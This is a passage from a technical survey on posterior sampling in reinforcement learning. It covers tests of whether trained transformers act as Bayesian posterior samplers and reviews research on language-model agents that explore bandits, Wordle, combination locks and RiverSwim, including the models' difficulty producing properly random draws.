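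*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) also removes the rewards. The network receives only which of two actions, or which of two whole episodes, someone preferred. As long as the labels are still optimal actions, the derivation at the start of this section still applies, because it holds for any kind of data. Suppose arm A is either 1 better or 1 worse than arm B, with equal probability, and a comparison favours the better arm with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. A perfectly trained network would choose A 73% of the time after one comparison in A's favour, and 88% of the time after two. The derivation doesn't cover other versions of the method, which learn from preferences alone, without optimal labels. Dong and colleagues report results comparable to those of methods that use rewards.

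### Testing trained networks for posterior sampling

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts. They count a network as a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed rule for acting in each environment would together produce its action probabilities. Any such network must have two properties, whatever the prior.

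*Sufficient-statistic invariance* means that the network's output depends only on the summaries of the data that determine the posterior. For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, these are the numbers of pulls and successes, so the order of the results doesn't matter. For arms with normal noise of known variance, they are the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. To test for this, Chen and colleagues sorted the data by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with others that had the same total, and compared the network's action probabilities before and after. Each test used 5,000 bandits and checked whether the average difference was zero.

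The *martingale property* means that an agent's current belief equals the average belief it expects to hold after seeing more data. In the two-arm example, one more pull of B moves the probability that B is the better arm to 0.47 or 0.20, with equal chances, and the average is still 1/3. To test the property, Chen and colleagues had the network extend one dataset 5,000 times with its own predicted actions and rewards, then compared the average of the later action probabilities with the original ones.

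DPT doesn't predict rewards, so it can't continue a dataset. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and that arm's reward. GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling runs and predicts the next action and its reward, much like Algorithm Distillation with reward prediction added. The table shows how many tests rejected each property at the 5% level, over Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits.

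| Network | Invariance rejected | Martingale property rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not testable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Most rejections had p-values far below one in a billion. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the data could not affect them. Both networks still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test, so sensitivity to order isn't the main cause of the failures.

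### How much the rejections show

A small error can produce a tiny p-value when the sample is large. With 5,000 samples, if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, an average shift of 0.001 in an arm's probability is 3.5 standard errors from zero. The tests show that the networks aren't exact posterior samplers, but they don't measure how much reward the networks lose as a result.

The invariance tests also use data that would almost never occur in practice. Fifty different rewards would fall into ascending order by chance about once in $3\times10^{64}$ cases. The replacement rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the training noise. An exact Bayesian agent that knew the noise level would ignore both the sorting and the replacement. A network that is accurate only on realistic data could fail these tests and still act almost correctly in use.

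The martingale tests start from ordinary data, but the one for DPT′ has a different flaw. The network learns to predict the reward of the best arm, so it generates each new reward as though the arm pulled were the best. In the two-arm example, B succeeds with probability 0.50, or 0.70 assuming B is the better arm. Using 0.70 to generate the result of pulling B would raise B's probability of being best from 0.33 to 0.39 on average, so even a network with the exact posterior would fail the test.

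GDPT is the better case because it predicts the rewards that followed. Its fairest test is probably the linear bandit, where the prior and the noise are both normal, so a Thompson sampler and a normal prediction of the next reward can both be exact. In the other bandits, even a perfect copy might drift slightly because the normal distribution is only an approximation. All 20 tests in the linear bandit rejected the martingale property, which is hard to attribute to approximation error.

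### Equal regret with different rules

Despite these failures, GDPT's regret in Gaussian bandits closely followed Thompson sampling's. This is possible because regret depends only on how often the agent pulls each arm. Suppose the same results can arrive in two equally likely orders, and the exact posterior gives B a probability of 0.3 after either. A network that outputs 0.2 after one order and 0.4 after the other violates invariance, but on average it pulls B as often as Thompson sampling does, so its expected regret on that pull is the same.

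On Lee and colleagues' five-armed bandit, DPT matched the scores of both Thompson sampling and UCB, which makes no random draws. The scores alone could not show which of the two rules DPT resembled. This matters because PSRL's regret bounds carry over to a network when its procedure is equivalent to PSRL, and equal scores on a set of test tasks don't establish that equivalence.

Chen and colleagues tested only bandits, with four-layer networks, and left problems with states to later work. In a bandit every pull is a new episode, so the tests can't show whether a network keeps one guess long enough to act on it. The tested version of DPT doesn't, because it leaves out its earlier actions. The hidden-goal grid would be a natural next test. Its exact posterior is a list of 21 probabilities, which one could compare directly with a network's outputs, and a record of the agent's steps would show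 whether it reaches one possible goal before turning towards another.

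## Can a language model carry out Thompson sampling?

Each transformer in the previous section was trained on a single family of tasks. A general language model, like those behind chatbots, can act in an unknown environment without such training, and it can be used in two ways. One is to describe the task, list what has happened so far and ask for the next action, which leaves the exploration to the model. The other is to run PSRL as a program that calls a language model for each step, such as updating a belief written in words. PSRL then determines how the agent explores, and the model only has to do each step correctly.

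### Asking a model to explore

In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits and found that the models didn't explore reliably without substantial help. Only one of 32 prompt designs worked, according to *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026). In that design, GPT-4 reasoned step by step over a prepared summary of the results.

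Gurjar and colleagues compared Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters, with Thompson sampling. In their bandit, the best arm succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the others. *Temperature* controls how randomly a language model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. DORA is a program that prompts the model for several different actions, scores each by the probability the model assigns to its wording, and chooses among them less and less randomly. The table shows averages over 500 pulls.

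| Method | Pulls of the best arm | Regret | Runs without the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 82% | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 25.7 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 70% | 28.7 | 0% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 68% | 34.6 | 0% |
| Greedy rule | 52% | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 10% | 90.0 | 90% |

The last row matches what would happen if the model picked an arm at the start of each of its 20 runs, never switched, and chose the best arm in two of them.

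Newer models make much better use of past rewards. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) asked models which of five arms had the highest average reward so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, while GPT-5 mini was always right. Picking that arm is the greedy rule, however, and an agent also has to decide what to explore next.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how well players interpret evidence separately from how well they choose what to test. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. The best strategy, always testing the available button most likely to be biased, succeeds in 67.8% of games. Humans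 and the best model, GPT-5 mini, each succeeded in about 61%. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from testing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Several models read the evidence at least as well as humans, but all of them chose their tests less well. The task doesn't require random draws, so an inability to make them can't fully explain the models' poorer choices.

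The best models can nevertheless search a map thoroughly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, gave 13 models unknown grids in which they had to find several places and visit them in the right order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Across the models, the rate of wasted exploratory moves predicted success almost perfectly, and models did better when given an explicit list of the cells they had seen. Neither this study nor the one by Guiomar and colleagues included a Thompson sampling baseline. A careful search can do better than Thompson sampling in a deterministic grid anyway, as the hidden-goal grid showed.

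### Three models for three steps

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, took the second approach. The designer first writes a prior in ordinary language. Each episode then has three steps.

1. One model reads the current summary of what the agent knows and writes down a single hypothesis about the environment that fits it.
2. A second model receives this hypothesis and the current state, and chooses the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. It does this until the episode ends.
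3. A third model reads the record of the episode and rewrites the summary, including how uncertain the agent still is.

All three can be the same language model with different instructions, and none of the instructions asks it to explore.

The hypothesis can specify an MDP without listing every transition and reward. One of the test tasks was a version of Wordle, in which the agent has six attempts to find a hidden word of five different letters. It enters one letter at a time and learns whether that letter is in the right place, elsewhere in the word, or absent. The hidden word determines every transition and reward, so drawing a word is equivalent to drawing an MDP. If the hidden word is CRANE, a run might go as follows.

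| Episode | Word drawn and entered | What the third model adds to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SLATE | A is third and E is fifth; no S, L or T |
| 2 | BRAKE | R is second; no B or K |
| 3 | GRACE | C is first; no G |
| 4 | CRAVE | No V |
| 5 | CRANE | Solved |

Suppose that after the second episode the possible words are CRANE, CRAVE, CRAZE, DRAPE, FRAME, GRACE, GRADE, GRAPE, GRAVE and GRAZE. Entering GRACE would test only two new letters. The rules also allow the agent to enter GCVZP, which would produce a different answer for each of the ten words, so the agent would be certain to solve the puzzle in the fourth episode. But GCVZP can't be the hidden word, so no hypothesis would lead the agent to enter it. The same weakness made Thompson sampling ignore the sign in the 100-door problem, and Arumugam and Griffiths point out that their agent had it too.

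### Results in four tasks

Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with three other designs in the language tasks. In *Reflexion*, a model writes advice for itself after each episode. *ICRL* puts past episodes, or a random selection of them, in the model's input. *ICPI* uses language models to predict the results of actions, then uses those predictions to try to improve its policy. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

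| Task | Episodes × steps | Runs | Result for PSRL with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit | 100 × 1 | 20 | Less regret than exact Thompson sampling at the best temperature |
| Customer service | 20 × 1 | 20 | No other design significantly better; far ahead with a corrected prior |
| Combination lock | 8 × 3 | 20 | Less regret than the other designs |
| Wordle | 6 × 5 | 40 (ICPI: 10) | Less regret than the other designs |

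The bandit result doesn't mean that the agent carried out Thompson sampling better than the exact algorithm. One arm succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%, and a hundred pulls are few enough that exploring less can improve the result. With the sampling model's temperature at 1 or below, many runs looked greedy, and Arumugam and Griffiths expected regret to grow linearly in longer runs. The agent came close to Thompson sampling only at a temperature of 1.2. An exact sampler has no such setting, because the posterior alone determines how much its draws vary.

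In the customer-service task, the agent had to find the cause of a customer's problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. Other language models played the customer and judged the outcome. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities, and sometimes the list left out the true cause. In the corrected version, GPT-4o saw the true solution and had to include it in the list, but chose what probability to give it. This removes the error in the prior but gives the agent information that the other designs didn't have.

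The lock had a code of three different digits, giving 720 possibilities, and the agent received the same kind of feedback as in Wordle. ICPI never received a reward in either task and ended up acting at random. Reflexion's early advice was to try untested digits or letters, but it included no plan for doing so. Every design did better in Wordle with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but the best design other than PSRL was still not significantly better with DeepSeek-R1 than PSRL was with GPT-4o.

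These results show that the structure of PSRL helped GPT-4o explore, but not how close the agent came to exact Thompson sampling, which a short program could run on a list of 720 codes. Arumugam and Griffiths did compute the Bayes-optimal policy for the lock. They also used language models to build an information-directed sampling agent, which had less regret than their PSRL agent on the lock. In Russo and Van Roy's bandit with a revealing arm, the information-directed agent pulled the revealing arm first and then the best arm every time, which the PSRL agent couldn't learn to do.

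### When transitions are random

Planning, the fourth step of classic PSRL, is easy in these tasks because the best plan for a known word is to enter it. Planning is harder in RiverSwim, which Arumugam and Griffiths shortened to three states and episodes of six steps. Swimming upstream succeeded 35% of the time, and the rewards were 1 at the far end and 0.005 at the start.

With GPT-4o, the agent's regret grew almost linearly over 40 runs, though the agent still did better than Reflexion and ICRL. GPT-4o misread probabilities, planned poorly, and occasionally dropped a transition from the summary, which could stop further learning. With o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the agent's regret flattened and was about as low as classic PSRL's. Switching to o1-mini hardly affected Reflexion and made ICRL worse.

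When the river grew to four states, with 20 steps per episode, regret was linear again, even with o1-mini. The summary still had the correct counts, but the hypotheses kept including nonexistent transitions with invented rewards. Even when a hypothesis was nearly right, the model often failed to identify crossing the river as worth more than repeatedly collecting the small reward.

Arumugam and Griffiths expected better models to solve this, and o1-mini is far behind current ones. But a program can already do this part exactly. Planning takes about 108 multiplications in the three-state river and 640 in the four-state one, by the formula given earlier for backward induction. A language model that can write and run code could therefore leave the counting, sampling and planning to a program. Harris and Slivkins found that GPT-4 with a code interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2 without one in a numerical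 task where the best arm depended on the situation. Language models are more useful for hypotheses that are hard to put in a table, such as what is wrong with a customer's device.

Another approach uses the model only to suggest options. Harris and Slivkins asked models for a short list of promising films, or of titles for a scientific abstract, and let a standard bandit algorithm explore the list. Exploration worked much better with these lists than with lists made without a language model. The algorithm can be Thompson sampling, with an exact posterior and exact draws, but it can't find a good option that isn't on the list.

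### Is a written summary a posterior?

Arumugam and Griffiths call the summary a posterior for convenience and acknowledge that it isn't one in the statistical sense. A correct summary can still contain the same information as a posterior, even if it includes no probabilities. In Wordle, if all words are equally likely at first, the facts about letters and positions determine the exact posterior, which is uniform over the words that fit. In a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, the counts of successes and failures for each arm are enough.

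The customer-service task has no such set of facts. The model has to judge how much more likely one cause becomes when the customer reports a blinking light, and nothing ensures that its judgements follow Bayes' rule. Current models can be quite accurate when the problem is well defined. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's loss into the part due to wrong beliefs and the part due to poor decisions given those beliefs. On one synthetic task in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning had a total loss of only 0.005 on a normalized scale, all of it due to its beliefs. Llama 4 Scout had a total loss of 0.029, of which 0.022 was due to its beliefs.

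A language model also has expectations that the designer never wrote into the prior, and in PSRL terms these act like a second, hidden prior. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) varied the names of the arms. Names that suggested a high or low reward made the models explore less, which improved their results when the suggestion was right and made their results much worse when it was wrong. Neutral names can reduce the problem, but they also remove any useful knowledge that the original names convey.

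### Do the draws match the probabilities?

Even with a perfect summary, Thompson sampling requires a draw with the right probabilities, and language models are bad at this. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers 99.7% of the time. Models often described the required distribution correctly but still failed to sample from it, and changing the temperature didn't solve the problem.

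The errors can be very large for unlikely outcomes. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. Larger models did no better across a range of distributions. Training the small model to match stated distributions reduced this probability to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct value. If heads meant pulling an arm that is almost certainly bad, an agent with this error would keep pulling it long after Thompson sampling had nearly stopped.

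Draws can also vary too little. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that when models generated people's heights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the heights had a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. In the first section's example, Thompson sampling chooses arm B a third of the time. If the draws for both arms had only 30% of the correct standard deviation, the agent would choose B about 7% of the time, which is close to greedy. Arumugam and Griffiths saw similar behavior at low temperatures.

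Biased draws do less harm in Wordle than in tasks with noisy rewards. Each wrong word drops out after one attempt, so a model that prefers common words will still get to the others, and when all the remaining words are equally likely, there is no strong reason to try one before another. With noisy rewards, an agent has to return to uncertain options at the right rate, so the probabilities of its draws matter much more. Success in Wordle or on the lock is therefore weak evidence that a language model can do Thompson sampling in a noisy environment.

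The simplest remedy is to take the randomness from outside the model. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a supplied random number into a draw from a stated distribution, though they could fail when the conversion was complicated. If the summary gives three causes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random number between 0 and 1 is 0.62, the second cause is selected. An ordinary program can also do this step if the model can list its hypotheses with probabilities.

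### Sampled instructions for robots

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola et al., 2026) compares its method for training robots to posterior sampling. A robot told to close a microwave picked up a mug instead. A second model, given recordings of the failures, generated other instructions, and "push on the microwave door until it shuts" worked. The robot keeps one sampled instruction for a whole attempt, as a PSRL agent keeps its hypothesis for an episode. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful behaviour more reliable. On three tasks with a real robot, the method tripled the average success rate in less than an hour. But the method involves no explicit Bayesian inference, and the instructions are different ways of prompting the robot to act, not hypotheses about how its environment works.
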